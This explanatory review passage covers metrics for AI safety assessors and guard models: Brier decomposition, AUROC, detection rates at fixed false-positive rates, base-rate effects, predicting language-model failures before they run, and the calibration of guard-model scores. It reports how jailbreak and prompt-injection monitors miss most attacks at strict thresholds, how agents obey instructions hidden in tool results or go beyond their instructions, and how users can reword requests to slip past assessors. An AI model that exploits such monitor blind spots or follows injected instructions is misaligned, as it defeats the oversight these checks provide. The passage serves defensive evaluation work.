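- **Resolution** is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.16)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.16)² = 0.0484. It measures how far the groups' observed rates differ from the base rate, and a high value is good.
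- **Uncertainty** is 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.1344. It depends only on the base rate, so the assessor can't change it.

Together they give 0.018 − 0.0484 + 0.1344 = 0.104. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) expresses uncertainty as the variance of the outcomes and resolution as the variance of the observed rates across scores, so the difference between the two groups accounts for 36% of the variance in outcomes (0.0484 / 0.1344).

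The constant forecast of 0.16 has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.1344. An assessor beats it only if its resolution is larger than its reliability error, as it is here. Replacing the score of 0.90 with 0.60 would remove the reliability error and lower the Brier score to 0.086. The assessor that used only 0.49 and 0.51 has a Brier score of 0.240, much worse than the constant forecast, even though its ranking is perfect.

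*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to strictly proper scores for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. Lane points out that if every case has a different score, each group contains a single case and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. Analysts therefore have to group similar scores or fit a curve to them, which can bring back the problem of choosing bins.

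*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows that choosing a recalibration method by calibration error alone can make classifiers much less accurate. An earlier study had found that one method gave the lowest calibration error for several image classifiers. The method replaced each class's scores with the observed frequencies in their bins and didn't force the results to add up to 1. Resin reanalysed the predictions of seven classifiers, using a fitted rising curve instead of fixed bins to estimate the parts of the Brier score. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes, the method cut average miscalibration from 0.039 to 0.003 (both multiplied by 100), but average accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled.

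Brier scores are also misleading when the subject systems have different base rates. If only 0.1% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, an assessor that gives every reply a zero probability of being unsafe gets a Brier score of 0.001. To compare assessors across language models, *PredictaBoard* uses Winkler's score, which adjusts the Brier score so that a perfect assessor gets 1 and one that always predicts the model's average success rate gets 0.

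### The area under the ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows discrimination alone. For every possible threshold, it plots the detection rate (the share of unsafe cases flagged) against the false-positive rate (the share of safe cases flagged). The area under the curve, or AUROC, has a simple meaning, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

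AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 16 × 84 = 1,344 pairs of one unsafe and one safe case. The unsafe case has the higher score in 912 of them and the same score in 400, so the AUROC is (912 + 200) / 1,344, or about 0.83.

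The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It therefore does not measure calibration. Random rankings average 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1 whatever the base rate, which makes the AUROC convenient for comparing assessors of different systems.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

A company runs its assessor at one threshold, usually one that flags few safe requests, while the AUROC averages over all thresholds. Suppose every attack scores above 94% of safe requests and below the other 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, but the assessor catches no attacks at a threshold that flags 5% of safe requests and catches all of them at one that flags 7%.

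Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AUROC* that a detector with a high AUROC can miss most attacks when few false positives are allowed. They tested detectors that read a chatbot's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.942. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, it caught 11.4% of the attacks. Loosening the threshold so that actual false positives rose from 5.4% to 7.6% brought detection to 100%. For the same family on Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918 and detection was 0.2%. With only 1% false positives allowed, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across 12 families, although average AUROCs were as high as 0.962.

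Gao reports a similar gap for a monitor of high-stakes requests, which had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64.2% of those requests at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Another of Gao's monitors, for agents that obey malicious instructions hidden in tool results, had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 cases at the 5% setting, though 38 was fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance.

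A detection rate at 1% false positives also depends on the test data. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a detector of prompt injections whose developers had reported 71% detection at 1% false positives. On PromptShield's data, PromptGuard caught 12.8% of injections at 1% false positives, and 22.8% at its default threshold, which produced 2.9% false positives. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) adds that choosing the threshold on the same harmless cases used for the test, as its own evaluation did, overstates how well the detector would do in real use, where the operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

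The harmless cases also have to resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of ordinary instructions. The same thresholds for MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chatbot.

Supporting a false-positive limit also requires a minimum number of safe cases. If developers set the threshold at the highest score among m independent safe cases, the chance that more than a share α of all safe cases would exceed it is at most (1 − α)^m. Gao calculates that keeping this chance below 5% requires at least 59 safe cases for a false-positive limit of 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 1% requires 299 and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Having enough safe cases doesn't guarantee that the threshold will catch any unsafe ones.

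When a monitor checks an agent's steps, its false positive rate can be much higher per task than per step. If it wrongly flags a safe step with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n safe steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and ten steps, that is about 40%. Errors on the same task are probably related, which would usually lower this figure, but a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per step could still interrupt a large share of harmless tasks.

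Monitors can be compared fairly only at the same false-positive rate, because any monitor catches more harmful prompts if it flags more prompts overall. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared monitors of a chatbot's internal activity with the chatbot's own refusals. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the chatbot refused. Monitors that read the activity just before the reply then caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for refusals. Part of the difference arose because the researchers' automatic phrase search missed some refusals that were worded differently.

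### Why most flags can be wrong

A low false-positive rate doesn't mean that most flags are correct. Suppose an assessor detects 90% of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The company uses it on 100,000 requests:

| Base rate | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 of 1,000 | 990 of 99,000 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 8% |

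The assessor is equally good in both rows, and its AUROC would be the same. The share of correct flags, also called precision, falls because there are fewer unsafe cases to find. With detection rate s, false-positive rate q and base rate π (here a probability, not a system's profile), precision is

sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

The likelihood ratio, s/q, is 90 in this case. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates that the ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be correct at a 1% base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would have to be at least 999. An assessor that detects 90% of unsafe cases could then flag no more than about 0.09% of safe ones.

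Test sets often contain a far higher share of unsafe cases than real traffic does, so the precision measured on them can be much too high. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go beyond their instructions, describes a judge with 95.4% detection and 5.6% false positives. In the test set, 8.1% of cases are rogue, so about 60% of the judge's alerts are correct. The paper calls 8.1% realistic, but if only 1% of an operator's cases were rogue, about 15% of the same judge's alerts would be correct.

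Researchers can correct for this by calculating precision at a stated base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes 8% and counts a monitor as informative only if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that misses exactly 25% would need a false-positive rate below about 2.8% to meet both conditions.

The base rate can be hard to measure if the labels come from a judge that makes mistakes. If 0.1% of replies are unsafe, a judge with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate will label about 1.09% of replies unsafe, nearly 11 times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that for rare violations the judge's false positives matter much more than its misses. Developers can correct the measured rate by subtracting the judge's false-positive rate and dividing by the difference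 between its detection and false-positive rates. In this example, (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) gives back 0.1%. But a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the result. If that rate were really 1.05% instead of 1%, the true share of unsafe replies would be only about half the estimate.

### Scoring the assessor and its subject together

None of these measures is enough for a buyer choosing between chatbots that each come with an assessor. A chatbot that gave an unsafe reply to every request would be as predictable as the complaint router that always picks a wrong department. Its assessor could get a Brier score and an ECE of 0 by always giving a probability of 1 that the reply will be unsafe, so a leaderboard based on either measure would rank the least safe chatbot first.

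*PredictaBoard* avoids this by scoring each pair with an accuracy-rejection curve. The analyst rejects requests one by one, starting with the riskiest, and plots the share of good results among the accepted requests against the share of requests rejected. In the running example, the curve starts at 84%, the share of replies that are safe when the analyst rejects nothing. After the analyst rejects the 20 requests scored 0.90, 76 of the remaining 80 replies (95%) are safe.

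The predictably valid region is the share of cases that the operator can accept while keeping the error rate among them within a chosen tolerance. It is related to the validity envelope and can be measured. In the example, the region is 100% at a tolerance of 20% unsafe replies, because only 16% of the chatbot's replies are unsafe. It is 80% at a tolerance of 5%, and zero at 1%. For the chatbot that is always unsafe, the region is zero at all three tolerances.

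The ranking of two model-assessor pairs may change with the error tolerance, as it did in some of *PredictaBoard*'s comparisons. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve combines all the rejection rates into a single number, but the predictably valid region at a given error rate is more useful to an operator who already knows that rate is acceptable.

The tolerance applies to the average, so the region can include requests that are very likely to get unsafe replies. If 95 requests always get safe replies and five always get unsafe ones, a 5% tolerance lets in all 100, even if the assessor identifies the five perfectly. The curve also depends only on the order of the scores, not their calibration. To find the right threshold for new requests, the operator needs calibrated scores or a separate set of labelled cases.

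*PredictaBoard* measures correct answers, so a chatbot gets no credit for refusing. If developers applied the same measure to safety, a chatbot that refused every request would have a predictably valid region of 100%. They would therefore also have to count how many ordinary requests the chatbot answers.

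## How well can an assessor predict a failure before the system runs?

An anticipative assessor sees the request but not the reply, so it has to rely on how the subject system did on earlier requests. Most studies of such assessors predict whether a language model will answer an exam question correctly, because correct answers are easy to check, so "failure" here usually means a wrong answer, not a harmful one. In one of the most successful studies, the average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question and 0.75 on benchmarks new to the assessor, but many other assessors did little better than chance.

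### Building and testing an assessor

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, describe the standard procedure for a language model:

1. Developers run the subject system on test cases that it didn't see in training. If it had memorised the answers, the assessor would learn to expect success where the system has no real ability.
2. They score each output. For case i, the label zᵢ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
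3. They turn each prompt pᵢ into a list of numbers, f(pᵢ), called features. These may be simple word counts or an embedding, a long list of numbers from a neural network that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. They fit a model h that converts the features into a probability of success.
5. They test the fitted model on cases it has not seen, first from the same benchmarks and then from a different one.

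Fitting means finding the adjustable numbers φ (phi) in h that make this total as small as possible:

Σ_i ℓ( h_φ(f(pᵢ)), zᵢ )

Here ℓ is a penalty such as the logarithmic score. One of the simplest choices for h is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights are part of φ. Developers usually try several kinds of model and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. To score a new prompt, they only need to compute its features and apply h.

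A few thousand labels may be enough to train an assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors for OpenAI models on about 21,000 questions from 22 reasoning datasets, and cutting the training set to 3,000 usually made little difference.

Developers have to be careful when they split results from many systems into training and test data. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had results from 255 models on every case, and kept all the results for a case on the same side of the split. Otherwise the assessor could have learned from one model's failure that a case was hard, then got credit for predicting that another model would fail on it.

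The test on a different benchmark is more realistic, because users of a deployed chatbot will ask about things that none of the training exams covered. With a random split, the test questions come from the same exams as the training questions, so the assessor can score well by learning which exams have questions the model often gets wrong.

### What early rejection can save

*Reject Before You Run*, an early study from 2022, used a random forest to predict whether GPT-3 and similar models would reformat data correctly. Rejecting every case with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

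Suppose a model would fail on 500 of 1,000 cases. At these rates, the operator would reject about 230 of those cases, along with 8 that the model would have answered correctly, before running it. That would save almost a quarter of the computation and raise the success rate on the remaining cases from 50% to about 65%. But the model would still fail on 270 cases, so a filter this cautious is better for saving money than for guaranteeing quality.

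Some of the failures were probably easy to predict, because the records covered models of different sizes and prompts with different numbers of worked examples, and the forest could learn which combinations almost never worked. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on such tasks, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Exam questions and 41 language models

*PredictaBoard* tested assessors on harder questions and a wider range of models. It paired each of 41 language models with 12 assessors (four ways of turning text into features, each combined with three classifiers), for 492 pairs. The assessors had no access to the language model's output or internal activity. They were trained on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics.

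Most pairs of assessor and language model did about as well as random scores or a constant forecast. Only a few were noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15 (a perfect assessor gets 1). No set of features was consistently best. The assessors with a high AUROC were all predicting accurate language models. For the weak models, more detailed features made the forecasts worse than a constant one, probably because the assessors had learned accidental patterns in the training data.

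The predictably valid region, the share of questions an operator can accept within a given error tolerance, was a reasonable size when the operator tolerated 20% errors. This was a fairly easy target, because the best language model, a version of GPT-4o, answered 75% of the questions correctly. The region was much smaller at a tolerance of 10% or 5%, and at stricter tolerances it was close to zero for every pair of language model and assessor. It shrank because the assessors couldn't tell which questions the language model would answer correctly. With a perfect assessor for GPT-4o, an operator with a tolerance of 5% could have accepted about 79% of the questions, made up of all those GPT-4o got right and a few it got wrong.

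Results were worse again on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that the assessors had not trained on. Calibration worsened most, and the best pairs on MMLU-Pro were no longer the best. The predictably valid region also shrank, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to the unfamiliar questions. *PredictaBoard* had no BIG-Bench Hard results for its three GPT-4o models, so this test also lacked the most accurate language model.

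*PredictaBoard* also examines the worst errors of the pair that did best at the 20% tolerance. In the five worst cases where the assessor was confident and GPT-4o was wrong, the questions were short and many looked straightforward. In the five worst where the assessor was doubtful and GPT-4o was right, the questions were very long and many were about law or engineering. The paper attributes these errors to GPT-4o and considers the assessor's estimates reasonable. But the same pattern would appear if the assessor had simply learned to treat length and subject as signs of difficulty, in which case better features might have prevented some of the errors.

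A year earlier, Pacchiardi and colleagues had also found that their assessors did poorly on unfamiliar datasets. They suggested that embeddings might fail to capture what makes a question hard, or that language models might be inherently unpredictable on unfamiliar tasks. If the first explanation is right, assessors with better features should do better on new benchmarks.

### Rating what a question demands

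*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each question by what it demands of whoever answers it, whereas an embedding mostly reflects what the question is about.

Researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating the demands a question makes. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes to read and complete. Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can meet the demand at one level as at the level below. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

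GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five of the paper's co-authors rated a sample of 900 and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. If a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because its second ability is 2 and the question requires 4. Their main assessor is a random forest, which learns such relationships from data instead of comparing the levels directly. It estimates the probability of success from a question's 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. They trained a separate assessor for each of 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

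They compared it with two assessors that work from the text of the question. One was a random forest that used the average embedding of the question's words. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success. The table gives the AUROC, with the expected calibration error in brackets. Both are averages over the 15 language models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

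| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest on demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Forest on word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked questions as well as the forest on demand ratings did, but its probabilities were less accurate. The differences were much larger on new benchmarks, where the forest on word embeddings did slightly worse than chance. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.398, so it tended to give higher scores to the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, while the forest on demand ratings got 0.826. The forest on demand ratings did worse on models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, its AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks.

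### Why the ratings transfer better

The most likely explanation is that a demand rating means the same thing in every benchmark. Suppose an assessor's training data contains chemistry questions, which the language model usually gets wrong, and questions about dates, which it usually gets right. An assessor that uses word embeddings may learn that words like "molecule" predict failure. This helps it assess other questions from the chemistry benchmark but not a law exam. An assessor that uses demand ratings can learn that the model usually fails when a question needs level 4 reasoning, which may well be true of law questions too.

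Using only 19 features per question probably also helps, because the forest has fewer accidental patterns to learn. Zhou and colleagues report comparable results with just six of them.

The ratings are still less accurate on new benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues think gaps in the training data cause this. The demands of some benchmarks, such as the chemistry one, hardly overlap with those of the others, and few questions were so hard that the strongest models reliably failed them. Zhou and colleagues expect that more varied data would make the ratings as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, but they haven't shown this.

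In the supplement to the version that *Nature* published under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) list some limits on prediction that no rating of demands can remove. A model may guess the right option in a multiple-choice question or remember the answer from its training data, and they conclude that the effect of this seems quite large. Its output may also vary from run to run or change with small differences in wording. The results suggest that poor features caused part of the earlier failures, but some unpredictability would remain even with perfect ratings.

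### How to read the headline numbers

The average AUROC of 0.84 in *General Scales* isn't directly comparable with *PredictaBoard*'s 0.7, because the tests were different. *PredictaBoard* trained and tested its assessors on questions from a single benchmark, while *General Scales* mixed 20 benchmarks, some much harder than others. Suppose half the questions come from a benchmark where a model gets 90% right and half from one where it gets 30% right. An assessor that could only identify which benchmark a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.81, even though it would give every question in a benchmark the same score. This may be why even averaged word embeddings reached 0.805 on familiar tasks. The results on new benchmarks are therefore more informative, though they also mix benchmarks of different difficulty.

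The choice of questions may also have made failures easier to predict. Two language models graded the answers, and Zhou and colleagues dropped about 12% of the questions because the graders didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. When an answer is hard to grade, it is probably also hard to predict whether it will be right. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks, whichever assessor they used.

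Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published study, reports that the method predicted success or failure with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 version of the study, these two models answered 71% and 68% of the questions correctly. Predicting success every time would therefore have been right about 70% of the time, and the method makes roughly 60% fewer wrong predictions than that.

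The forest that uses demand ratings trains in four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. But before the forest can score a new question, GPT-4o has to apply 18 rubrics to it, with step-by-step reasoning for each. For a short request, this could easily take more computation than running the subject system. The method therefore makes more sense for deciding which kinds of task to give a model than for screening every message.

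### Assessing a new model from 100 cases

Collecting thousands of new labels each time a company replaces its chatbot may be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for a way to reuse the results of older models. They trained a single assessor on many language models at once:

h_φ( g(m), f(p) )

Here f(p) again describes the prompt, and g(m) describes the language model m. Pacchiardi and colleagues used the model's results on about 100 reference questions as g(m), written as a list of ones and zeros, rather than facts such as the number of parameters, which companies often keep secret. The developers of a new model only have to run it on the reference questions and give the list to the assessor.

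In many of the experiments, f(p) recorded how similar the new prompt was to each reference question. The assessor could then lower its estimate of success if the new prompt closely resembled a reference question the model had failed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions. The first had results from 14 OpenAI models, and they kept every version of GPT-4 out of the assessor's training data. The second had results from 30 models by various companies, and they held out those from Anthropic and Meta. The held-out models were therefore quite different from the ones the assessor had learned from.

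On familiar kinds of question, an assessor trained only on the new model's results was always better than the shared assessor, but usually not by much. In the OpenAI collection, the new model's own assessor needed results on more than 26,000 questions for training and validation. The shared assessor needed the new model's results on 100 reference questions, as well as full results from the older models. It nearly always matched or beat two alternatives that used less data, one that ignored the new model's results and one that trained only on the 100 reference questions.

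Pacchiardi and colleagues tried several ways of selecting informative reference questions, but a random selection did about as well. Using more than about 100 questions brought little improvement.

On unfamiliar datasets, no method was consistently best and most predictions were poor. In some tests, assessors that did not use the new model's results did better than the shared assessor. A company could therefore use 100 cases to update an assessor for the kind of work it already covers, but not to extend it to a new kind.

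Rare harms would be another problem. If a chatbot gives an unsafe reply to one request in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 random requests will produce no unsafe replies. A fairly safe chatbot and a very safe one would then usually have the same reference results. Developers would have to choose reference requests that often lead to unsafe replies, rather than pick them at random.

### Which loss should the assessor learn from?

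Assessors can also predict quantities, such as the size of an error or the toxicity of a reply. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues asked whether an assessor predicts a quantity best when it is trained on that quantity. In their example, a system estimates how much energy a household will use, and the assessor predicts the squared error of the estimate. The obvious approach is to train the assessor on squared errors, but it could instead be trained on another measure of error, called a proxy, and its predictions converted into squared errors.

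They compared the two approaches on 20 datasets of tabular data. In ten, the subject systems predicted a number, and in the other ten they predicted a category. For numbers, the best proxy was the logistic error:

L = 2 / (1 + e^(−B|d|)) − 1, where B = ln 3 / (average |d|)

Here d is the difference between the estimate and the true value. An error of average size gives L = 0.5, and L never goes above 1. When an error grows from the average to ten times the average, its square grows 100-fold, but L only rises from 0.5 to almost 1.

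With XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, assessors trained on the logistic error ranked cases by squared error better than assessors trained on squared error. Their wins exceeded their losses by eight across ten datasets, and by three when the comparison was for absolute error. Where the subject systems predicted categories, the logarithmic score was the best proxy, and training on it usually predicted two other scoring rules better than training on those rules directly. Proxies that recorded whether an estimate was too high or too low predicted the size of the error poorly, because their predictions tended towards zero.

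Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that the logistic error has an advantage because it limits the influence of outliers on training. Very large errors are often accidents that no assessor could foresee, and squaring them gives them too much influence.

The comparison measured how well the assessors ranked cases, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that the converted values are right. For example, if the absolute error is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a perfect assessor of absolute error predicts 5. That converts to a squared error of 25, but the true average squared error is 50. Anyone who needs the size of the expected loss would have to correct for this difference.

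The study included no language models. It matters little for assessors that only predict "safe" or "unsafe", but it could matter for those that predict graded outcomes, such as how much damage an agent causes. However, a safety team may care most about the largest losses, and a proxy that gives them less weight could make the assessor less useful in those cases.

### From correct answers to safe behaviour

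*Beyond the high score*, the 2025 paper on groups of AI agents, comes closer to predicting good behaviour. It studies the Melting Pot contest, in which agents play games that involve both cooperation and competition. The paper uses each entry's results to infer a profile of its prosocial abilities, which help a group cooperate, and then uses that profile to predict the entry's performance in the games. Some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities than higher-scoring ones. A forecast of the score alone would therefore be a poor guide to how cooperatively the agents behave.

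The other results above are about correctness or the size of an error, and it is unclear how far they apply to safety. *PredictaBoard* proposes using the same method on safety benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues describe *General Scales* as purely about capabilities and suggest adding safety demands in future. Mishra and colleagues tested prompt-only classifiers, which predicted harmful replies with some success but raised many false alarms.

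Difficulty doesn't explain unsafe behaviour the way it explains wrong answers. A language model gets a question wrong when it demands more than the model can do, so greater ability helps. But a chatbot can fail on safety by answering an easy request that it should have refused, and a more able chatbot may give more dangerous help. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that safety may need a different kind of scale, which they compare to personality scales, where both extremes are usually bad. A chatbot can be dangerous because it refuses too little or useless because it refuses too much.

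Unsafe replies are also much rarer than wrong answers. Suppose an assessor has an AUROC of 0.84 and its scores for good and bad cases form two bell curves of equal width. If its threshold is set to flag 5% of good cases, it catches about 41% of bad ones. GPT-4o got 29% of the *General Scales* questions wrong, and at that rate about 77% of the assessor's flags would be correct. If only 1% of a chatbot's replies were unsafe, about 8% of the flags would be correct.

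Finally, people who want a harmful reply can reword their request until the assessor gives it a low risk score, whereas exam questions don't adapt in this way. *PredictaBoard* acknowledges that predicting which prompts cause harm could help attackers as well as developers, but argues that developers would gain more because they can fix the weaknesses before release.

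## How do guard models score a text, and are the scores calibrated?

Guard models label a text under a written policy, whereas the assessors in the exam studies learned from records of a language model's successes and failures. Guards can also give a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but tests since 2024 have found that these scores are usually too close to 0 or 1. In three comparisons of several guards, the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was between about 8% and 14%.

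### From two words to a probability

As language models, most guards work by predicting the next token. The operator's software fills in a template with the policy, the conversation and an instruction to say whether the user's message, or the chatbot's reply, is safe. The model then computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next. To get a score, the software keeps only the logits of the two verdict words and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1:

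p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / ( e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe) )

Here z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of "unsafe" and "safe". Some guards use "yes" and "no" or "harmful" and "unharmful" instead.

Suppose the logit is 4 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe". The score is e^4 / (e^4 + e^2), or about 0.88. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 14 and 12 would give the same score. A difference of 5 gives 0.993, and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995.

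The rescaled score doesn't show how likely the model was to produce either word. If the model gave a probability of 3% to "unsafe", 1% to "safe" and the other 96% to unrelated tokens, the score would still be 0.75. This seldom matters in practice. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two probabilities typically add up to nearly 1 before rescaling.

The formula doesn't account for how often similar texts have turned out to be unsafe, and the score can depend on things that have little to do with risk. Liu and colleagues gave six guards a message containing only a space. WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5%, Llama Guard 75.5%, and one version of Aegis Guard only 29.4%, which is a risk score of 0.71 for a blank message. When the message was the word "unsafe", Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell to 18.2%.

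A guard's score for a reply may also depend heavily on the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' replies with a blank, Llama Guard 3's average probability that the reply was safe was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of replies labelled unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. It made almost no difference for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate templates for judging prompts and replies.

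Operators can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared stated confidence with logit scores in six general-purpose language models instructed to act as moderators. Stated confidence had the lower ECE in all six, but it was worse at ranking the models' errors. Chegini and colleagues found that at a strict threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%, logit scores from QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of unsafe texts on average, while its stated confidence caught 10.0%. They suggest that the stated numbers are too coarse. If a model gives many safe and unsafe texts the same score of 95, no threshold can separate them.

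### Why training pushes scores towards 0 and 1

Developers usually train guards on hard labels, which mark each text as entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The usual training penalty is cross-entropy, another name for the logarithmic score. Let m be the margin by which the correct word's logit exceeds the other word's. The penalty is then

ln(1 + e^(−m))

The penalty is 0.127 for a margin of 2, 0.0067 for a margin of 5 and 0.00005 for a margin of 10. The verdict is correct at all three margins, but widening the margin always lowers the penalty further without bringing it to zero. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) explains that training therefore keeps pushing probabilities to the extremes even after the model classifies every training example correctly. According to *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022), training can lower the penalty on these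 examples just by making all the logits larger. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) traces overconfidence in image classifiers to the same widening gap between logits.

Guard models can become overconfident even though they are trained with the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper and should reward accurate probabilities. Suppose the training data contains ten nearly identical requests, of which annotators marked seven unsafe and three safe. A model that can't distinguish the requests gets the lowest penalty by scoring them all 0.7. But a guard with billions of parameters may learn to distinguish them by accidental details of wording, and it then gets a lower penalty by matching each label with near certainty. That certainty is justified on the training examples, where the guard is almost always right. On new texts the guard makes more mistakes, but its scores stay close to 0 or 1.

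### The first systematic measurements

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published the first systematic study of calibration in guard models. They measured the ECE of nine guards' verdicts on 12 public datasets. The table shows some of the results, with the lowest and highest ECE on any single dataset.

| Guard | What it judged | Average ECE | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4% | 4.4% | 33.8% |
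| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 16.1% | 7.6% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.5% | 9.0% | 68.1% |
| MD-Judge | Replies | 11.4% | 7.7% | 17.7% |
| WildGuard | Replies | 18.8% | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| HarmBench-Llama | Replies | 28.0% | 15.1% | 52.5% |

WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for prompts, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies. Liu and colleagues consider an error above 10% poor. The main problem was overconfidence. On one test set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence between 90% and 100%.

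If a guard were completely certain of every verdict, its ECE would equal its error rate. When nearly all of a guard's scores are extreme, its ECE therefore mostly measures how often it is wrong. This helps explain why ECE varies so much between datasets. A guard makes more mistakes on some kinds of text, and its policy also fits some datasets' labels better than others.

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these, but its ECE was 34.9%. The researchers take this as a warning that a guard can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities.

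But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more than that share to the ECE. If the F1 and ECE figures are right and cover the same prompts, most of the calibration error must have come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. A correction that only lowered WildGuard's confidence would then have made its scores on these prompts worse.

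Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the reply. Liu and colleagues grouped replies to jailbreaks by which of ten chatbots wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. The researchers suspect that guards trained on one chatbot's replies generalize poorly to the style of others. But WildGuard's training data included replies from several chatbots, and its ECE still ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Some of this spread may be chance, since each chatbot supplied only part of the test set. A company that changes its chatbot should therefore recheck its guard's calibration, even if the guard only reads text and its old training labels are still correct.

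### Guard models in 2026

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on seven datasets that they had held out when training their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows six of the guards.

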